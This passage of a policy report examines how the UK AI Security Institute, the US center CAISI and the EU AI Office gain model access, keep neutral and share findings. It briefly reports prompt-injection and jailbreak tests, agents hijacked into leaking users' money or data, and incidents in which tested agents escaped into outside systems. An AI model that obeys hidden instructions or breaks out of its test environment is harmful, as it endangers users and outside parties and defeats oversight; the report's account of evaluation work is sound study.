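A British court might also struggle to compel access to the model. Anthropic's London office may have no control over files that the parent company keeps in America. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office's ordinary power to demand documents did not cover material that KBR, an American engineering company, held abroad. KBR had British subsidiaries but did no business in Britain itself. Parliament can pass a law that covers material foreign companies hold overseas, but it has to make that intention clear. A right of access for UK AISI could fail in the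 first serious dispute if the law left this unclear.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what triggers the duty. If it applied only to models on sale in Britain, Anthropic could have withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI by continuing to sell it only to Americans. If it covered every model a company builds, Britain would be claiming a right to inspect products not sold there. There are good safety reasons for this, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Leeds. But the American government would probably resist it more than a request for voluntary access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two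 years "unserious".

His forecast looked better in September than after the reversal. Narayan got the request withdrawn within weeks and without any legal power, so Britain's relationship with the United States was useful. But Britain now needs two kinds of consent, because a willing company may still need its government's permission. The Commons science committee had warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

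### Whether the EU's power would have helped

The European Commission has a stronger legal position than Britain because it can fine foreign developers with models on the EU market if they refuse the access it requests under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Act also requires these developers to appoint a representative in the EU.

Bloomberg reported in September that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either, which left both Britain and the EU without access a month after the EU's powers began. The Commission had not publicly demanded the model, so its power had gone unused rather than failed. Mythos 5.1 would still have been a difficult first case, because Anthropic could have argued that a model available only to selected American organisations was not on the EU market.

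Even if a model were on sale in Europe, an American export order against sharing it would leave the company facing conflicting legal demands, as it would under a British law requiring access. The Commission could impose a large fine for refusing access, but that would not give the AI Office a model to test. A court would have to decide whether the order excused the refusal.

Even a legal power to inspect does not always secure access. A 2002 law let the American Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Citing state secrecy and national security, the Chinese government kept the Board from fully inspecting firms in China and Hong Kong for well over a decade. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China signed an inspection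 agreement in August 2022, and that December the Board announced that it had full access for the first time.

The Board's legal power was not enough until the United States threatened to cut off Chinese companies' access to American investors, which the Chinese government wanted to keep. The EU could similarly threaten to restrict an American model on its market. Carrying out the threat would harm the EU too, because European businesses would lose the model and the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. The threat also wouldn't work for a model that the developer doesn't sell in Europe. Still, the Chinese case suggests that a legal power can help in negotiations between governments, where Britain had only goodwill to offer.

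### A demand that would settle the point

The Commission's power to compel access can be fairly tested only on a developer that has clearly refused. If the developer would have agreed anyway, as Anthropic may have done with ENISA, nobody can tell what the law added. After a refusal, the Commission would have to demand access under Article 92, and observers could see whether the developer complied, how long it took, and whether the AI Office got the weights or only an ordinary connection to the model. The best test would be an American model not yet on sale, because UK AISI's main achievement has been getting access to such models by agreement. The Commission may first have to persuade a court that the Act covers them.

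If the developer refused for commercial reasons and then complied, critics of voluntary testing would have good evidence that legal force works where consent fails. A refusal backed by the White House would be a harder test of the legal power. If the Commission got a model despite an American export order, the case for giving UK AISI similar powers would be much stronger. If the two governments negotiated a settlement, it would be less clear whether the legal power had helped, since Narayan achieved that without one.

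Each restricted model Anthropic releases tests whether voluntary access will last. If UK AISI receives the next few before launch, September's refusal will look like an exception. An open dispute between Washington and London about something else would be a harder and more informative test, because the White House could withhold permission for access to put pressure on Britain.

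## Whether a body without regulatory power stays neutral

Supporters of separate institutes also expect them to be neutral, so that the public and other governments can trust their findings. Neutrality here can mean independence from at least four things: the developers whose models an institute tests, the government of the day, any enforcement case, and the country's commercial interest in seeing its own AI companies succeed.

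A lack of regulatory power protects testers only from the pressures of an enforcement case. Suppose American testers find that a popular American model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the web pages it reads. If their institute has no regulatory power, they can report an uncertain result without worrying about a court case. But the developer could still refuse to show them its next model, a cabinet secretary could tell them to publish nothing until after an election, and officials who promote American technology might want them to spend their time on Chinese models.

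### The US center and the White House

When Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. CAISI still tested unreleased American models but concentrated on "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In July 2025, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

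A new government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, and the Biden administration had set the previous ones. The events of 2026 are more troubling because they affected who ran CAISI and whether the public saw its results.

In April the White House asked the head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, he lost a scientific post over a political quarrel. But his appointment had raised a different problem, because he would have been in charge of testing his former employer's models. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during President Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the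 Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order, though CAISI continued to test models for the government's own use. The White House had also made it remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the center, by then called CAISSI, was still not publishing its research.

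The White House also became more involved in running the center. Around April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage it with him. By October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and Kratsios. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* takes this account from The Information, a technology news site. A White House official told the site that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

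Critics fear that the White House could have the center's findings changed or toned down to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, also objects to treating model safety as a matter of national security, because he thinks this encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

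There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Deference to industry probably does not explain the halt in publication, because the reported pressure came from security officials, while OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's role. OpenAI may have done so because it preferred a civilian tester it knew to security agencies that might delay its releases. Whatever the reason for the halt, it does harm, because customers cannot guard against weaknesses they don't know about and other scientists cannot check unpublished tests.

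Britain gives some support to the hope that closeness to political leaders brings money. UK AISI began with the prime minister's personal backing and now has about eight times the budget of the US center. In November the US center's allocation was still $10 million a year, although two White House officials had been helping to manage the center for about seven months.

Closer ties could weaken the center's independence from enforcement. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force that reports to him and his chief of staff. One of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Hindustan Times. The commission can bring cases against AI companies under consumer law. There is no public report that the center gives the force its findings, but a developer might well ask whether it does before telling the center about a fault.

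The center also relies on industry for some of its tests. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests and testing systems, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the center. The answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified the possible misuse. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose the subject, and Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. But Meta, which makes its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so outsiders have to trust Scale not to show Meta the questions.

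### The evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so its results apply to the models, not to DeepSeek's app.

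In one security test, CAISI gave AI agents an ordinary task and hid a hostile instruction in the material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using the American models. In another test, CAISI made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreaking technique. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

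The best American model also solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model and cost 35% less on average. When CAISI asked about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party promotes its own account, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many claims that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did.

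Much of the criticism concerned how CAISI and the Commerce Department presented these results. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware and had turned ordinary weaknesses in safety training into a national security scare. Lutnick said the evaluation proved that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The hijacking test could show that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse, but not that this had anything to do with China.

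The measurements can also be criticized. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without any filters DeepSeek might add, whereas American companies can put extra filters around the models they host. CAISI made the comparison fairer by including gpt-oss, which anyone can download. The gaps in the security tests were also so large that choosing different American models would probably not have reversed them.

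CAISI's choice of subject is harder to defend as neutral. Two months earlier, the AI Action Plan had told it to test Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI asked American models the same questions, but it tested all the models only for the Chinese government's propaganda. A broader test could have included misleading claims by several governments, including the American one. CAISI still had good reasons to examine DeepSeek, since companies were building its models into their products, but an accurate and useful evaluation can also serve a country's commercial interest.

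The White House may be more willing to let the center publish bad news about Chinese models than about American ones. In 2024, under its first name, the center published joint evaluations with UK AISI of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In July 2026, after the White House had reportedly stopped the center's own reports, the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. However, the British institute published this assessment, and one case is too little to establish a White House policy.

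### Britain's institute and its department

The UK government's 2023 founding paper gave the new institute a remit covering safety and security. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that "Safety" in its name would become "Security". The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the government's decision to drop bias. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, so it was easy to suspect that ministers wanted to please the new American administration.

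The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It has since studied how chatbots inform voters, how they flatter users and whether they would sabotage safety research, according to the AI Security Institute's list of publications. But none of the titles since the change mentions bias or discrimination, so ministers seem to have influenced what it studies.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment and bring AI into public services. When Kyle announced the institute's new name, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its models in those services. By the end of 2025 the government had broad agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which included commitments to work with the institute. These commitments help the testers get access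 to models, but they also give ministers a reason to worry that a harsh report could upset a company whose investment they want.

The institute's dependence on companies for access may affect how it speaks about them. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute was "in daily conversation" with the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This mild reply is what one might expect from a tester that hopes to get the next model, though Anthropic had treated other foreign organisations the same way.

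Staff also move between the developers, the institute and the prime minister's circle. The institute recruited some of its first leaders from DeepMind. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer, and in 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's AI Adviser, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A prime minister gets better advice from somebody who understands the tests, but it's harder for an institute to contradict a policy that one of its leaders helped to shape.

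UK AISI has still published unwelcome results about American models. It reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, days after the news that the White House had asked OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers. Google DeepMind would be a harder test of its neutrality, because the company is American-owned but based in London and is the closest thing Britain has to a national champion in AI. The institute has tested Gemini 3 and has a research partnership with the company that includes sharing data and publishing together. Yet no title or summary in the institute's list of posts names a Google model. This may be innocent, since UK AISI doesn't give every test its own report and sometimes describes models without naming them.

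*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A new British law might give it a right to see models, so that it no longer depends on the companies' goodwill for access, but it would still belong to a department that wants those companies to invest in Britain.

### The European Commission

The European Commission is, by design, not independent of enforcement. Its legal right to examine models makes it more independent of developers than UK AISI, but it also gets technical help from industry. In November 2026, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported that a group led by Capgemini, a French consulting firm, would build cyber tests for the AI Office and carry out assessments on demand.

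Capgemini partners with Mistral, the leading French developer, to supply Mistral's models to business customers. The Commission's rules on the independence of outside experts would make Capgemini an awkward choice to test models from Mistral or its competitors.

No national government can dismiss the Commission the way a US president can dismiss the director of the US center, and the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But most commissioners are politicians nominated by national governments, and they have to consider trade, defence and relations with Washington as well as AI safety. The AI Office belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, which also promotes European technology companies. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees the Office, is responsible for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

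The Commission could therefore be too hard on American developers or too easy on European ones. During negotiations over the AI Act in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the most general models with self-regulation, partly out of concern for companies such as Mistral. The Commission could also soften a finding about an American model to avoid a trade dispute. Its first investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is not evidence of bias, because both companies had disclosed serious incidents. How the Commission treats a European developer after a similar incident will be better evidence of whether it is biased.

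### Who checks the evaluators

Developers can take the Commission to court, but not UK AISI. The institute answers to ministers. Parliamentary committees can question its director, but they often have to rely on what he tells them. In the United States, Congress controls the center's budget and can summon officials. Three months after Congress began asking about the missing reports, the center was still not publishing its research.

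In July 2026, tests run by UK AISI caused an incident that affected people outside the institute. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the security alert and disclosed the incident in August. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider whether to give models open internet access as they became more capable. It warned GitHub, the platform involved, before publishing, and began checking past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an outside review by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The accompanying technical report ran to 35 pages and gave five possible causes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

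UK AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It said the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, had supported this work and that most testing could resume.

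UK AISI was frank about its mistakes, and few organisations would have published as much. But it investigated itself and was working out the scope of the outside review with the reviewer, METR. METR is a reasonable choice because it understands such tests, but it uses similar methods and works with some of the same developers. Unlike developers under the AI Act, UK AISI had no duty under AI law to tell anyone about the incident. The planned amendments to the cybersecurity bill could close that gap if they covered public-sector testers as well as companies.

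### Safeguards

A statute could protect an institute from the government of the day by defining its purpose, so that a minister would need the legislature's approval to change it. It could also give the director a fixed term, which would have made the dismissal of April 2026 more embarrassing for the White House but might not have prevented it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures and has no regulatory power, and its commissioner has a four-year term. Trump still dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, hours after the Bureau reported weak job growth. He claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures.

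Congress could try to forbid dismissal except for misconduct. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law against banks. The US center's lack of regulatory power might help such a protection survive, because the Court was especially concerned about one official holding so much power without answering to the president. A British statute would not face this constitutional obstacle, though a later Parliament could repeal it.

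A duty to publish may protect findings better than a fixed term. The Bureau of Labor Statistics releases its figures on dates it announces in advance, so people notice if one is missing. Developers release models at irregular times, but a law could require an institute to publish a summary within 90 days of testing one. If officials held back dangerous details, they would have to say so and name who made the decision. UK AISI already publishes some of its dealings with ministers. Its directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026, and the institute posted the letter on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

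However, if access is voluntary, a developer may refuse it to a tester that must publish bad news. A duty to publish would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access. Without one, the institute could at least publish a list of the companies that refuse, which Britain has so far declined to do.

To be independent of developers, an institute also needs money from elsewhere, preferably guaranteed for several years. Guaranteed funding helps against political pressure too, because a government that renews the budget every year can punish the institute without dismissing anyone. Conflict-of-interest rules could bar a tester who has just left OpenAI from evaluating its models for a year or two, though this would be difficult for a small institute that hires heavily from the industry.

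In November 2026, New York launched a testing program at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a state-backed partnership. The researchers don't need a developer's permission, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They therefore won't have access to unreleased models, which UK AISI sees because companies trust it.

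The AI Office most needs protection from its own enforcement cases. Written test plans and separate staff for testing and investigation could provide some of that protection.

The simplest protection against national commercial interest is a published rule for choosing which models to test. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, a standard that does not depend on a model's origin. A government could also require its institute to run the same tests on domestic and foreign models and publish both sets of results. Joint testing helps if the partners have different interests. Britain and the United States might both be pleased to find weaknesses in a Chinese model, so a result that Singapore's institute had confirmed would be more convincing.

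## What the institutes and the EU AI Office have shared so far

Public testers from several countries have run joint tests since 2024, and the AI Office has taken part although it is also a regulator. What testers can give each other falls into five levels:

- test methods and code, such as a set of hacking tasks and the program that marks the answers
- results on public models, which anyone can download or pay to use
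- general findings about risk, for example that AI agents are getting better at long cyberattacks
- results on unreleased models
- a company's secrets or security weaknesses, such as a working jailbreak that the developer has not yet fixed

Developers have more to lose towards the bottom of the list, but the danger to the public doesn't follow the same order. For example, a set of questions about making pathogens is only a test method, but it could still help a terrorist. Canada's institute took account of this in a 2026 post on what evaluators should share, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The institute favoured openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold biological and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks.

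### The International Network

Most of the sharing that involves the AI Office goes through a group that first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024), members agreed in their mission statement to work together on research, testing practices, ways of interpreting test results and help for countries with less expertise. These broad aims did not oblige anyone to share results on a particular model.

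The AI Office had a leading role from the start. With Britain, it coordinated the Network's joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The statement called for assessments that other testers can reproduce and decision-makers can act on. The other members were evidently willing to let a regulator help write their common methods.

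In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST later dropped it from the name of its industry consortium too.

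Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs. The guidance builds on a NIST document, so American methods still shape those the AI Office has agreed to.

### The first two joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on general knowledge, use of several languages and whether it made things up when it was supposed to rely on a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examines each member's role in all the published exercises, describes the AI Office's contribution to the pilot as unclear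 because the published report names only the three leaders.

In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the EU as a participant but not the United States, which Adan and colleagues include. Singapore's institute ran two downloadable models in ten languages on its own testing platform, and the other participants checked the answers in languages they knew. In Kiswahili, for example, the models sometimes gave part of a harmful instruction along with a disclaimer. The exercise also had a cybersecurity part.

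Participants in both exercises shared test methods and results on public models. The second exercise also produced a general finding that safeguards can fail differently from one language to another. Companies had little to fear from either exercise, because the AI Office could have downloaded the models and tested them itself.

### The third joint test

In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on AI agents, which plan their own steps and use tools such as email or a web browser. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led on cybersecurity.

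Singapore's institute tested two models for fraud and leaks on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only by refusing. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's money or private data. There were also ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. The tools only simulated the agent's actions.

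The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Neither passed more than about 57% in any language. In the previous exercise, which used conversations instead of agents, the best scores reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues thought agents might be harder to make safe, but cautioned that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

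The scores were also low partly because the agents lacked skill. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or, in some cases, by being unable to use the tools, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Better tool use could therefore raise a model's safety score without making it more cautious. Each model also attempted the tasks only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

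Two other models marked the agents' behaviour, and people then marked it again. On average, one model disagreed with the human markers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, usually because the models were more lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the marking models classed this as harmless. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated marking like this would be poor evidence in an enforcement case unless people had checked it.

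For the cybersecurity work, Britain, Australia and the AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. All three started with the same settings, which allowed ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each team then changed some settings to see how much they affected the results. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, while the other's results hardly changed. Doubling the token limit led to almost no additional successes. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability.

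UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warned that the finding about token limits might not hold for more capable models, and by the summer of 2026 the finding no longer held. Because testing methods may go out of date within a year, the AI Office needs regular contact with other testers.

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) stresses that the Office was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations. Adan and colleagues add that others had designed those tests. Kenya, by contrast, wrote ten fraud tasks that Singapore then ran. The published reports don't show Canada's institute, which has no regulatory power, running a model in any of the three exercises. The reports don't explain how members divided the work, but being a regulator evidently did not keep the AI Office from hands-on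 testing.

In this exercise too, the members shared only test methods, results on public models and general findings. The report does not name the main models, two of which were available only through their developers' services, but nothing in it suggests that any of them was unreleased. The members who ran the models must have known which ones they were, so anonymity protected the developers more from bad publicity than from the AI Office.

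All three exercises took place before August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise when they wrote in November 2026. The exercises show that institutes will work with a future enforcer on public models, but not whether they will be as open now that the Commission can fine developers.

### Agreements between governments

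Britain and the United States have gone further with each other. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that on 1 April 2024 they agreed to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a public model and consider exchanging staff. Jimmys Post's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests*, a less authoritative account, says they would also exchange information about models' capabilities and risks. It compares the partnership to the one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency, the two countries' electronic intelligence agencies.

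Later in 2024 the two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published joint reports once the models were out. This is the clearest public example of institutes sharing results on unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had given both institutes access, so they knew beforehand that their models' results would go abroad.

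Britain has since made agreements with other countries. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia that their institutes would share information on the capabilities of frontier models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada that allows for coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reports can be sent through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the text published in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. In November, Britain and Norway promised to explore exchanging knowledge of capabilities and risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

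The arrangements with the EU are vaguer. At a summit in Brussels in November 2026, the British and EU leaders said they would launch a Digital Partnership, which "could cover" AI security and safety, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. They have not settled how it will work, and they promised to protect their "regulatory autonomy", as ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reported. The AI Office had held "technical dialogues" with the American institute by early 2025.

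The table shows what is publicly known about exchanges between Britain and the United States, and between the AI Office and either of them.

| Level | Britain and the United States | The AI Office with either of them |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and code | Shared | Shared through the Network |
| Results on public models | Shared, for example on Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3 | Shared in the second and third exercises |
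| General findings about risk | Shared | Shared through the Network |
| Results on unreleased models | Shared on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | No published case |
| Secrets or security weaknesses | Extent unknown | No published case |

The gaps in the right-hand column may partly reflect secrecy. If British testers had warned the AI Office about an unreleased model, both sides would have had good reason to keep the warning private, because the developer might object and an attacker might learn where to look for weaknesses. The British government does not say which of its institute's findings it shares with which foreign counterparts.

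### The Oxford study

In *Looking Ahead*, a March 2025 brief from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues suggested how the AI Office and UK AISI could divide and share their work. They distinguished four degrees of cooperation. In collaboration, staff from both bodies work on a problem together. In coordination, each body adapts its own work to fit the other's. In communication, they keep each other informed without expecting any change. In separation, they act independently.

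Thurnherr and colleagues split most tasks among several of these degrees. For example, the two bodies might test released models together, share tools and agree on who would evaluate which systems, but each would work alone on evaluations that needed sensitive information or special access to a model. The brief recommended close collaboration on standards and preparation for international summits, and regular communication about incidents and emerging risks. It also suggested a memorandum of understanding and funding for researchers to rotate between the two bodies.

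The brief gives three reasons for separation. Sharing sensitive or proprietary information with more people makes a leak more likely. Some cooperation would take more staff time than it is worth. Governments also have different priorities, and Britain might accept a risk that the EU would not. Thurnherr and colleagues tell readers to keep in mind that the AI Office is a regulator and that UK AISI handles companies' proprietary information, but they do not list the Office's power to punish companies as a reason for separation.

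This is a sensible first sorting, but it leaves the hardest cases unresolved. The brief recommends that the two bodies tell each other about incidents, except highly sensitive ones such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026, UK AISI and the AI Office both had strong reasons to compare what they knew, yet under this exception they might have said nothing to each other. A better rule would let them share the general lessons of an incident while withholding the sensitive details. For example, UK AISI could tell the AI Office that agents were escaping from a common type of test environment without revealing how to break into any particular company.

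### Law, politics or access

In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the American center the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. An official with that task would be reluctant to send the EU AI Office a finding that the office could use against an American developer.

The instruction does not forbid sharing, and it can even be a reason to stay in the Network, where American officials can steer other countries towards NIST's methods. It also probably does not explain why the United States missed the third exercise. If the Australian list is right, the United States had already missed the second, four months before the instruction. The US institute was also very small and may have had other priorities.

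For much of the period, the AI Office's lack of access and staff is enough to explain why it shared so little about unreleased models. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, while the AI Office had done no technical evaluations. The AI Office therefore had few findings to exchange for British or American ones. By early December 2026 the Commission had still not used its new power to test a model.

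Political conflict can also stop sharing when no regulator is involved. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, though by mid-October the institute was evaluating the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this access would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. Britain now has a reason to be careful about what it tells the EU, because Washington might restrict access again if a British finding led to a European fine.

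It is harder to show that the AI Office's legal role matters by itself. Article 78 of the AI Act restricts how the Commission may use and disclose confidential information, but that does not explain why other governments would withhold theirs. The AI Office also lacks a secure channel like Canada's, but this proves little, because the EU is outside the Five Eyes for reasons that long predate the AI Act. Japan and Singapore would make a better comparison, since they are also outside the alliance and their institutes cannot fine developers. Thurnherr and colleagues mention that Britain has run pre-deployment tests with both, but do not name the models. If these were unreleased frontier models, the AI Office's exclusion would look more like a consequence of its powers.

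ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could provide a more direct comparison, because it has been testing some of the same models as UK AISI and does not enforce the AI Act. If UK AISI compared results with ENISA but withheld them from the AI Office, lack of access could not be the reason, and relations with Washington would probably be much the same in both cases. The most likely explanation would then be the Office's power to fine developers. UK AISI might still refuse to share results with either if it expected ENISA to pass them to the Commission.

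## What the law lets an institute and a foreign regulator tell each other

Suppose UK AISI discovers that users can get round the safeguards of an American developer's unreleased model. It wants to tell the AI Office which model has the problem, but not how the attack works. The warning would be of little use to an attacker, but the developer would still care about it because it identifies the product and could lead a regulator to investigate. The AI Office might also make the discovery first and want to warn UK AISI.

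### From Britain to the EU

UK AISI would first have to check what it had promised the developer. Some of the British government's general agreements with AI companies are public. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) outlines the "shared intent" of the company and the department that houses UK AISI to work together. But the terms on which developers hand over particular models are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI needs a developer's permission to pass on a finding, or whether the terms allow it to tell a foreign regulator.

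English law also protects confidential information when the contract doesn't mention the point. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held that a public body that receives confidential information for a public function generally must not use it for other purposes. It found that the tax authority had broken this duty when a senior official spoke to journalists, off the record, about a film investor and his company's tax schemes. A passing comment can therefore be unlawful, and keeping the warning general would not be enough to protect UK AISI.

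If a company complained that UK AISI had given its confidential information to a foreign regulator, the institute would have two good answers. The British government announced in 2023 that the institute might share findings with regulators and partners abroad, so a company that handed over a model later could hardly claim to be surprised. English law also allows some disclosures of confidential information in the public interest, and telling a foreign regulator about a serious danger is easier to justify than telling a newspaper. Neither answer would help much if UK AISI had signed a contract that forbade the disclosure and the danger was modest.

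Trade-secret law probably matters less here. In Britain, as in the EU, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A working attack might qualify, since it could reveal how the safeguard operates. The mere fact that an attack exists is less likely to qualify, because the British government has already said publicly that every system its institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. The developer might have a better case for treating the existence of the unreleased model as a trade secret.

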